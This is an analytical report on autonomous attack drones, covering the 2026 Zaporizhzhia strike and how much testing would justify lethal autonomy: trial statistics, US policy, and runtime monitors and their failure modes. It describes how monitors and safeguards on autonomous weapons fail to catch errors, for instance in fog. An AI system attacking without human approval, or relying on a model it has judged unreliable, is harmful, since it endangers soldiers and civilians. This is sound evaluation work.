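The evidence in earlier reports was even weaker. In 2021, a UN report raised the possibility that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter had attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed a death. Reports from 2023 described Ukrainian drones that found and struck vehicles without human help, with no known casualties.

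### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone, exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed the case. Operators had apparently sent about six drones towards a petrol station and let the software choose what to hit there, probably propane tanks.

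The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. That makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone without antennas might follow a programmed route.

Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in Molniya wreckage. These computers can run target-recognition software, but they can also run optical navigation, and the module contained images of the terrain. The computer's presence alone does not show that the drone chose a target.

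The best evidence is the module's code, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists said it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as pre-programmed and trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If so, its developers also faced the problem that real petrol stations may not look like simulated ones.

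All of these findings come from one side in the war. Officials showed the Times journalists the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. Hindustan Times and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* leave out that condition when they report her statement.

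The drone missed its probable target. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station, and Hindustan Times reports that it hit the wall of an apartment building near people sheltering there. The recognition software may therefore have worked even though the approach failed. Guidance that steers straight towards a chosen patch of the image could explain the miss, but so could a gust of wind or a late correction. Meduza does not mention the weather, so there is no basis for blaming the weather.

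The strike killed civilians, so it was not fratricide. It was very unlikely to be, because the petrol station was 14 kilometres from the front line and presumably no Russian troops were nearby. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones over Zaporizhzhia in successive waves since May. Those drones had few chances to hit Russian forces, even if they performed badly.

Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons away from its own troops. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza wrote in August that no deaths from those attacks had come to light. Using such weapons only where there are no friendly troops is a safeguard against friendly fire, but the tests provide little evidence of how the same drones would behave over a contested front line.

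### What Ukraine's September tests measured

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government programme for military technology, ran a more systematic trial in September 2026. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), it was the first large test of automatic guidance to use the same scenario and clear criteria for every product. Seven companies took part, using multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, then lock on to a moving vehicle and hit it.

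Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

This is a fairly low bar for an individual product. If a drone hits with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70 percent of the time would pass 78 percent of the time. The overall result is more informative, because if all seven drones hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6 percent of such trials. Most of the products therefore probably hit more than half the time.

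Even a perfect score in the trial would not have shown how likely a drone is to attack its own side. The trial tested last-mile autonomy, not autonomous target selection. The published criteria require a hit on one target vehicle and do not mention friendly vehicles, decoys or a penalty for locking on to the wrong object. Censor.NET does not report the weather or say whether the trial was repeated in rain, fog or poor light.

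RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reports that interceptor drones used against Russian Shahed attack drones can reach their targets in bad weather once an operator has locked on, but it gives no hit rates for good or bad weather.

Manufacturers' hit rates have a similar limitation. Even if The Fourth Law's module raises hit rates as much as the company claims, it could also make friendly fire more common, because the drones would more often hit whatever they had locked on to, including the wrong vehicle. The ministry's count of successful AI-guided strikes also leaves out such mistakes.

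Failed trials add a little evidence about weather. The Kyiv Independent described the D4's flight in rain, and DW described the HX-2's aborted mission under cloud. In these accounts, neither drone hit anything it should not have, but the D4 was over a training field and a person could still call off the HX-2's mission.

### Why silence is weak evidence

None of these accounts describes a drone choosing its own target and attacking a friendly soldier or vehicle. This would be reassuring if such drones had flown many missions near friendly troops and somebody had checked what they hit. The only front-line case described in any detail involved ten drones. Even if all ten had a fair chance to hit their own side and none did, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26 percent per flight, at the 95 percent confidence level.

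An attack by an autonomous drone on its own side might also go unrecognised. A drone without a data link sends no video to its operators, and such weapons may leave few operator logs or other evidence, according to Small Wars Journal. A unit that later finds one of its trucks burnt may reasonably blame the enemy, and the people who launched the drone would know only that it had not come back.

The explosion usually destroys much of the remaining evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, journalists could examine Nvidia modules because some drones had failed to detonate, and specialists could read a module because it was not encrypted. If the drones had exploded and the module had been encrypted, investigators might have had little evidence beyond the absence of antennas.

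Armed forces also have reasons to keep quiet. The Ukrainian test became public only after two years, when a supplier talked about it. If the drones had killed Ukrainian soldiers, the unit would have had to admit both the deaths and its use of a mode that the ministry prohibits.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such incidents have happened. Suppose the public would learn of one in ten, a figure invented for this example. If there had been five incidents, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, compared with 100 percent if there had been none. Hearing nothing therefore favours "none" over "five" by a factor of only about 1.7.

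Patriot missiles, by contrast, hit crewed aircraft, whose loss their own forces could not overlook, and the crews who fired them could be questioned afterwards. Even so, the Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

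## How much testing would justify letting a drone attack without human approval?

Combat reports can't show how often a drone would attack its own side, so an army that wants to remove human approval needs evidence from tests. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95 percent confidence that a drone attacks friendly vehicles in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Those trials cover only one version of the software in one set of conditions.

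The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an example. If an army's drones met friendly vehicles 10,000 times a month, that rate would still mean ten attacks on them every month.

### Where the figure of 3,000 comes from

Suppose a drone fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so one result tells testers nothing about the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent:

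(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a drone completes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can find an upper limit, *p*, on its failure rate by solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. They reject any higher rate because it would produce *n* trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

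| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers have to set these rules in advance, because a team that keeps flying until the result looks good will overstate its confidence. If developers change the software in response to a failure, the count starts again.

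Good drones can also fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, would fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 26 percent of the time.

It is difficult to make test flights independent of one another. Flights on the same day share the same weather, ground crew and parked vehicles, so their results tend to be similar. Suppose testers make 30 flights a day for 100 days, and the correlation between results from the same day is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9. The 3,000 flights then count as about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1 in 260.

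### Friendly vehicles have to be in the test

A test flight with no friendly vehicle in view doesn't test whether the drone would attack one. If friendly vehicles appear in 5 percent of test flights, 3,000 flights without an attack on a friendly vehicle include only 150 useful encounters, enough to show that the failure rate is below about 2 percent per encounter. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 60,000 flights without such an attack.

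Testers can avoid most of those flights by putting friendly vehicles into every scene. They then measure the risk per encounter, and the risk per mission is

chance of meeting a friendly vehicle × chance of attacking it

If a drone meets a friendly vehicle on 5 percent of missions and attacks it in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, the risk of a friendly-fire attack is 1 in 20,000 missions. But the encounter rate has to come from battlefield data, and it can change quickly. If a retreat or a navigation error raises it to 50 percent, the risk per mission is ten times as high, even though the software is no worse.

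The friendly vehicles also need to be hard to identify. Three thousand encounters with the same clean, clearly marked truck would provide little evidence of how a drone would treat a muddy tank of a model that both armies use. The published criteria for Ukraine's September 2026 trial of guided drones did not mention friendly vehicles, so the trial could not have produced this kind of evidence, however large it was.

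### Sixty sets of conditions

Suppose an army wants to use its drone in five types of weather (clear air, rain, fog, snow and strong wind), at four light levels (full daylight, low sun, dusk and night) and over three terrains (fields, forest and towns). That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. If testers prove each one separately, they need about 180,000 clean trials, or about 3,000 for each combination. At 100 flights a day this would take 1,800 days, nearly five years, even if the right conditions were always available when testers needed them.

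Even 180,000 trials give 95 percent confidence only in each combination separately. A cautious way to be 95 percent confident that all 60 rates are below 1 in 1,000 is to divide the 5 percent chance of error equally among the combinations. Each combination then needs about 7,090 clean trials, for a total of about 425,000.

An army could instead spread 3,000 trials evenly over all 60 combinations and claim only that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each combination would get 50 trials, and passing all 50 can't rule out a failure rate as high as 5.8 percent. A drone that fails 3 percent of the time in forest fog at dusk, and never otherwise, has an average failure rate of 1 in 2,000. It would pass all 3,000 trials about 22 percent of the time. The average is useful if the mix of conditions in the war matches that in the test, but a foggy week near a forest would put many drones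 into the one combination where they fail.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Pooling treats related conditions as one. For example, if terrain does not affect the failure rate, the 60 combinations become 20 and the total falls to 60,000 trials. It is hard to know which conditions are related, because conditions that look alike to a person, such as the smoke and dust in *AegisBench*, may affect a detector differently.

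Hierarchical models estimate a separate failure rate for each condition but pull the estimates towards the average across conditions, most strongly where there are few trials. This works well if the conditions resemble each other. But if one is unusually dangerous and testers flew in it only a few times, the model will underestimate its failure rate.

In a designed experiment, testers choose the combinations of conditions that will teach them the most. With five weather types, four light levels and three terrains, they can choose 20 of the 60 combinations so that every pair, such as snow with dusk or dusk with forest, occurs at least once. This also cuts the total to 60,000 trials. The method assumes that no failure requires a particular weather, light level and terrain together. If the drone fails only in snow, at dusk, in a forest, testers may miss the failure because they leave 40 of the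 60 combinations untested.

Testers can learn more from each flight if they record near misses. Suppose a drone attacks when its software gives a vehicle at least a 0.8 probability of being an enemy. If friendly tanks typically get 0.1 in clear air and 0.7 in fog, fog is dangerous, even if the drone has attacked none of them. Near misses therefore help testers decide which conditions to test next. Using them to estimate a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 is riskier, because testers must assume that rare, extreme scores follow the same pattern as common ones.

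Testers can also use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with new results. If they judged that trials of a similar drone were worth 2,000 clean trials of the new one, they would need only about 1,000 more. The saving depends entirely on that judgement, and developers have an interest in setting the figure high.

The Pentagon has adopted a version of this idea for weapons that defend against drones. Under a new policy, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are to use relevant test data and earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions. The armed services are not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These details may have changed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued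 a "corrected copy" of what appears to be the same guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The policy does not cover attack drones, and applying its logic to them would be difficult. A retrained detector can run on the same computer in the same airframe, so the change may be invisible from outside. A move from summer to winter can also create a new risk, even though nothing on the drone has changed.

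### What a simulator can and can't replace

A simulator can run 180,000 missions and include snow whenever testers need it. It can also place a friendly tank in every scene and repeat a dangerous situation with small changes. How well does an error-free record in simulation predict performance in real flights?

Suppose each real mission has a simulated copy. Every real failure is one that the simulator also produced or one that it missed, so

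real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures the simulator misses

More simulated missions can reduce uncertainty about the simulated failure rate, but only real flights can measure how often the drone fails in ways the simulator misses. To show directly that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, testers would need about 3,000 real flights without a failure, the same number as without a simulator. They can use fewer only if they have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as detailed checks of how it models the camera and the air.

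Weather is hard to simulate. Programmers often add fog with one formula and one density for the whole scene, but real fog forms in patches and layers. They may draw falling snow but leave out the snow that covers the lens and a tank's roof and markings. In a real storm, wind also shakes the camera and cold drains the battery, which may force the drone to fly a different route and approach its target from another angle. Drivers may take other roads or park under cover, so the weather also changes which vehicles appear and where.

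Gains in artificial conditions may not carry over to real ones. In *AegisBench*, training a detector on artificial darkness barely helped it on real night pictures.

Simulators are more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a simulated drone attacks a friendly tank in fog, engineers can recreate the scene on a range and see whether a real drone does the same. If the simulated drone never attacks a friendly tank, the software may work well, or the simulated fog may be unrealistic.

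### An enemy who adapts

The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate. Unlike rain, an enemy can adapt to the drone and raise that rate by recovering wreckage, watching which attacks fail, and then creating the conditions that cause those failures as often as possible.

Suppose a drone attacks friendly vehicles in 1 in 1,000 test encounters, or 0.1 percent. The enemy then finds a way to raise the rate to 20 percent and uses it in one encounter in ten. The overall rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1 percent + 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.09 percent, about 21 times the tested rate. The result of the 3,000 trials was correct when testers ran them, but it no longer applies because the drone now faces conditions that the trials didn't include.

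Armies can look for a drone's weaknesses with a red team, a group that plays the enemy. Red teams are good at finding problems, but if one finds nothing in a month, the army learns only that this team couldn't find a weakness in that time. The army can't calculate from that result how often the drone would fail against an enemy with more time, more captured drones and different ideas.

Test results also go out of date as the enemy adapts. A trial against last spring's tactics may be of little use by autumn, so an army would have to keep testing for as long as it uses the weapon.

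### Retesting after an update

An update can change which vehicles a drone attacks even if the planner stays the same. When developers retrain a network on new snow pictures, they adjust weights that it also uses in clear air, so they can't assume that earlier test results still apply in any conditions. Repeating the trials for every version would be impractical, because a team that retrained weekly and wanted 3,000 flights each time would have to fly about 430 a day.

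The usual solution is regression testing, in which developers run the new version on a saved collection of earlier cases and look for any that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. With recorded video, this can take minutes instead of months.

Testers can also carry over part of the evidence from an old version of the software by comparing it with the new one. Suppose earlier trials put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the old version's failure rate. If testers now run both versions on 3,000 new scenes and the two make the same decision every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the versions disagree in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so the limit on its failure rate is 2 in 1,000. Nobody has to label the scenes, which saves work. But if developers rely on this method for ten updates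 in a row, the limit grows to 11 in 1,000, and confidence in the whole chain of claims falls.

A more basic limitation of recordings is that they only show what the drone saw on the route it flew. If the old software turned left and the new software turns right, the video doesn't show what the drone would see next. Recordings are therefore suited to testing a detector, but changes to navigation or re-planning need to be tested in a simulator or real flights.

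Test cases can also become less useful as developers reuse them. If developers see which cases the new version failed and keep adjusting it until it passes, a perfect score may show only that it has learned those cases. An independent tester can reduce this problem by keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate. It requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, along with testing, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. The tests must reflect realistic operating conditions and "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so a US drone with last-mile autonomy needs such tests.

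The Department of Defense aims to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It explicitly does not ask for the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. It asks for testing in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and its directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those thresholds could determine how many trials are enough, but the directive doesn't include any.

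Its definition of failure covers software errors and malfunctions as well as jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A developer therefore can't dismiss an attack on a friendly tank as the enemy's doing or as bad luck with the weather.

After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers are to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and to look for new "operating states" (new values of the variables that describe the system's status). Each new state may need its own tests, and changes in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole weapon. "Any further changes" clearly includes retraining, although this part of the directive does not mention machine learning. The Congressional Research Service gives machine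 learning as an example of a change that would require retesting.

These terms suit hand-written software better than neural networks. If an engineer adds a "search again" mode, the new state is easy to identify. Retraining a detector may change what the drone attacks without adding a state, so a tester who looked only for new states could miss the change.

The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Faults in the field need fast repair, but each fast repair creates a version with little test evidence of its own, and the directive does not specify how much testing that version needs before the weapon goes back into use.

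Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against attacks. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A drone approved for summer use might well need another review before flying in snow. It is much less clear whether weekly retraining counts as a substantial difference.

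In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. It is hard to know how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it, and the outlet later reported that it was still unclear whether any had.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

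The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gives no failure rate or number of trials either.

The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the principles in the 2023 directive call for testing within a system's defined uses. If the revision adopted the broader definition, testers would have to examine what a drone designed only for fair weather does in fog.

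The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. These were to be reviewed before being published "where appropriate". The memorandum allows the methods to be classified, so they may exist without the public knowing. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, argues for clearer definitions. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. The answer affects testing as well as law, because testers can't score the trial until someone decides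 whether an attack on a scattered tank is a success or an unintended engagement.

US targeting doctrine has a similar gap. NDTV reports that the version approved in April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The office responsible for much of this checking has shrunk. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able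 to oversee important programmes properly.

The cuts reduce the number of people outside the armed services who can question a test plan, for example because it includes no friendly vehicles or no fog. They don't directly reduce the number of test flights, because the services do most of the testing. Under the 2023 directive, this office approves operational test plans for the weapons it oversees, develops standards for realistic testing, and directs how data is collected after weapons are fielded. It also decides which new operating states need extra tests. Frequent updates would increase that work. So far, there is no public evidence that the cuts led the Pentagon to miss a fault in an autonomous weapon.

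The Pentagon is trying to field drones faster. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a project to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare and a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Such a command would understand drones well and could test them often, but it would also have a strong interest in using the weapons it was judging.

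According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the project's leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones in their November memo include new career fields, talks with Congress about purchasing authority, and the nomination of a commander. Vincent mentions no milestone for setting a standard of test evidence.

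### Learning through limited combat use

Combat can provide some of the evidence that tests can't, because the weather, the enemy and the confusion are real. An army could begin with a few drones in a restricted area and expand their use only if the results were good. It would also get some benefit from the drones in the meantime.

This could expose a bad drone quickly. If a drone attacks friendly vehicles in 1 of every 100 encounters, the first such attack will come after 100 encounters on average. An army that noticed it and stopped would suffer only one such attack, though even one might kill several people.

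Proving that a drone is good takes much longer, because the army would still need about 3,000 clean encounters to support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and someone would have to notice every failure. If the army recognises only one in ten attacks on its own vehicles, the invented figure used earlier for public reporting, the upper limit becomes 3/(0.1 × *n*) and the army needs 30,000 clean encounters. At a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, those encounters would include about 30 attacks on friends, of which the army would recognise about three. A second drone that filmed every strike would help the army recognise more of them, provided the weather was clear enough for filming.

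An army can make its early use of autonomous drones safer by sending them only to places without friendly troops, as Ukraine appears to have done in Crimea. But even 10,000 such missions without an error would not show how likely the drones are to attack a friendly vehicle.

A better way for an army to learn from combat is to keep human approval and record what the software would have done without it, which engineers call shadow mode. If the software selects a friendly truck as a target and the operator refuses the attack, the army learns of the failure without losing the truck. An army flying 10,000 missions a month, with friendly vehicles in view on 5 percent of them, would record 500 encounters with friendly vehicles a month and reach 3,000 in six months.

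Those encounters would still be a biased sample. An operator needs a working radio link to see the target, so shadow mode would produce little evidence from the jammed areas where an army most wants autonomy. Crews also avoid bad weather when they can. The HX-2 crew, for example, chose their day by the forecast. Operators also make mistakes, and if the operator and the software both take a friendly truck for an enemy one, the mistake will be recorded as agreement.

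The software would have to stay the same for those six months as well. A team that retrained it every week would produce 26 versions, each tested in about 115 encounters. If a version had no failures in 115 encounters, the team could rule out only failure rates above about 2.6 percent.

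## What can stop a drone that meets conditions it was not tested in?

No single safeguard can reliably stop a drone in untested conditions, but several used together can be much more reliable, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

| Safeguard | What it checks | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Whether the drone is inside its attack zone | The estimated position | The estimate drifts, or friendly troops enter the zone |
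| Time limit | How long the drone has been searching | A clock | Friendly troops arrive before time runs out |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Whether the picture resembles the training pictures | The camera and a threshold | It passes a misleading picture or stops a good attack |
| Weather-dependent autonomy | Whether conditions still suit the software | A correct reading of the weather, and often an operator | It misreads the weather, or no operator can take over |
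| IFF | Whether the target sends a friendly reply | Working equipment at both ends | The friend has no equipment, or the reply is lost |
| Shared positions | Whether friendly units are near the target | Recent reports and the drone's own position | The reports go out of date |
| Abort command | Whether a person objects | A radio link and time to react | The link fails and the attack goes ahead |
| Human approval | Whether a person agrees | A radio link and a usable picture | The person makes the same mistake as the software |

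Only the time limit works without a camera, a position estimate or a radio signal.

### Limits on area, time and weather

A drone enforces an area limit by comparing its estimated position with a boundary that people drew before launch. Engineers can write this check in a few lines of code and test it thoroughly, but if the drone's navigation drifts, it can still end up hundreds of metres outside the zone without triggering the check.

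Designers can make the zone where a drone may attack shrink as its position estimate gets worse. Suppose the zone is 2 km deep, and the drone may attack only if its estimated position is at least three standard deviations inside the front and rear edges. With a standard deviation of 20 metres, it loses 60 metres at each edge and can use the remaining 1,880 metres. With a standard deviation of 300 metres, it loses 900 metres at each edge, which leaves a strip 200 metres deep. If the standard deviation exceeds about 333 metres, the drone can't attack anywhere. This works only if the software estimates its position error accurately, and the estimate may be wrong if the wind has changed and no sensor has measured the change.

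A time limit gives the drone fewer chances to make a mistake. At the invented rate of 0.1 percent per minute used earlier, cutting a search from 150 minutes to 10 lowers the risk of attacking a wrong target from about 14 percent to about 1 percent. The time limit also restricts how far friendly troops can move after launch. Soldiers walking at 1.5 m/s cover 900 metres in ten minutes, so a commander needs to keep them at least that far from the zone, plus a margin for drift.

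Neither limit checks what the drone is about to hit. A friendly patrol inside the zone has no protection from either.

Armies can also restrict the weather in which a drone may attack. Safety engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may not hold outside it. They also point out that a model may not have learned everything inside the domain. For example, an army might approve a drone for "rain" although its training pictures showed mostly drizzle. The drone would then be allowed to attack in a downpour, even though its detector had not learned to work in one.

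### How software scores an unfamiliar picture

A runtime monitor is software that checks during flight whether the main system can still be trusted, and can restrict or stop it. One kind looks for unfamiliar input.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the detector's confidence scores are low. But a detector can give high scores to wrong detections, and it may detect nothing in a badly degraded picture, which leaves no scores to check.

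Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, describe a monitor that checks the picture itself rather than the detector's output. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow of length 1. During training, they damaged two different photographs in the same way, for example with blur and noise, and taught the network to give them arrows pointing in similar directions. The arrow therefore depends mainly on the damage, not on what the picture shows.

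Next they averaged the arrows of clean pictures. A new picture's score is

score = 1 − **z** · **μ**

where **z** is its arrow and **μ** is the clean average. The product **z** · **μ** is close to 1 if the arrows point the same way, so a clean picture scores near 0. As an invented example with only two numbers, let **μ** be (1, 0). A slightly hazy picture at (0.95, 0.31) scores 0.05, and one in dense fog at (0.5, 0.87) scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor would accept the haze and reject the fog.

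Becker and colleagues report that the score separated clean pictures well from degraded ones, including those taken in actual bad weather. They caution that a different camera may need a new threshold.

Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind would not show whether the detector is about to make a mistake. Ferreira and colleagues note that unfamiliar pictures can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. A sharp, sunny picture of an enemy tank captured by friendly troops would score near 0, and the drone might attack the tank.

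*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) proposes two separate checks. One scores the whole picture for changes such as weather, and the other searches for small regions that the model can't match to any object it has learned. The captured tank would pass both, because the model has learned its shape well.

### Missed dangers and needless aborts

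Every monitor of this kind needs a threshold. If the threshold is strict, the monitor catches more dangerous pictures but stops more good attacks.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attack runs would hit the wrong target. A strict threshold stops 95 of those 100, but also 270 of the 900 good runs. A looser threshold stops 70 of the 100 and 18 of the good runs. The strict threshold therefore prevents 25 more wrong attacks but causes 252 more needless aborts, or about ten for each wrong attack prevented. It is better if a wrong attack is more than about ten times as bad as a needless abort.

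The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that an attack would hit the wrong target, and let a wrong attack be λ times as bad as a needless abort. Attacking then has an average cost of λ*p*, and aborting has an average cost of 1 − *p*. The drone should abort when

*p* > 1/(1 + λ)

The drone should abort when *p* is above about 9 percent if λ is 10, or above about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000. People have to choose λ, just as they have to choose the friendly-fire penalty in the invented planner, and the rule works only if *p* is accurate.

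Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use this formula to decide which of a detector's boxes to keep. They tested an unmodified detector on road pictures, allowing it to miss 20 percent of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1 percent in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the misses just under 20 percent in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per picture.

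Darkness was much harder. On another set of road pictures, a threshold chosen for clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Night-time thresholds brought the misses back to 20 percent, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. A drone that used such a detector to look for people it must not hit would detect them everywhere and never attack, while one that used it to find targets would find dozens of false ones in every picture.

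Separate thresholds also require the drone to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor that adjusts the threshold automatically. The monitor improved results under noise and blur but made them slightly worse in fog, where it lowered the threshold so far that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra objects found.

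Fog can also weaken the monitor. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a driving model that plans a path and explains the plan in words. They added artificial fog to 1,996 recorded driving scenes and used a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the explanation changed. They counted a plan as unsafe if fog moved the path by more than 5 metres, on a measure that combines all the points along it.

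| | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that became unsafe | 18.1% | 47.3% |
| Share of unsafe plans the alarm caught | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| False alarms among safe plans | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Unsafe plans without an alarm, as a share of all plans | 4.3% | 18.9% |

The last row follows from the first two. Its figure grew more than fourfold because heavy fog produced more unsafe plans and the alarm caught a smaller share of them. False alarms also rose, so the alarm had become worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, not just more or less cautious.

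No drone could use this alarm in its current form, because it needs a clear picture of the same scene to compare with each foggy one. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene, which is far too slow for steering.

Monitors that check for impossible events have produced better results. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that tracks objects over time in driving scenarios. It caught 29 of 31 failures that the main system had missed, including one in which a nearby pedestrian vanished from the system's output without leaving the area. A drone could use the same check to detect that a friendly truck had disappeared from its list of objects when fog rolled in.

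The monitor missed two of the 31 failures because its rules did not cover them. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79 to 99 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6 percent.

### Lowering autonomy when conditions get worse

A monitor's alarm is useful only if it changes what the drone does. The drone could, for example, return some decisions to a person.

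*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, a 2021 paper by Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, proposed two ways for a drone to estimate the reliability of its vision model. The proposal was for DroneResponse, a system of small drones for emergencies such as river rescues. The drone would run the model several times, with random parts of the model switched off each time, and measure how much the answers varied. It would also compare the current weather with the weather in the training pictures.

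If the drone detected a likely victim and rated its model as reliable, it would start tracking the person and alert the operator. If it rated the model as unreliable, it would ask permission first. In one example, the drone detects a person with 43 percent confidence, just above its threshold of 40 percent. But it is snowing and the training pictures contain little snow, so the drone asks permission before tracking.

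The researchers had built some of the parts, including a weather classifier, but had not integrated or fully validated the system. The later studies by Becker and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj each measured something such a system would need, but none tested a drone that changed its own autonomy in flight.

The proposal suits rescue drones better than armed ones. If drones raise more alerts at once than the operator can answer, Abraham and colleagues would let the waiting drones use their best judgement. A rescue drone's mistake may waste a few minutes. Attack drones caught in the same fog bank might all raise alerts together, and using their "best judgement" would then mean attacking with a model they had just classed as unreliable.

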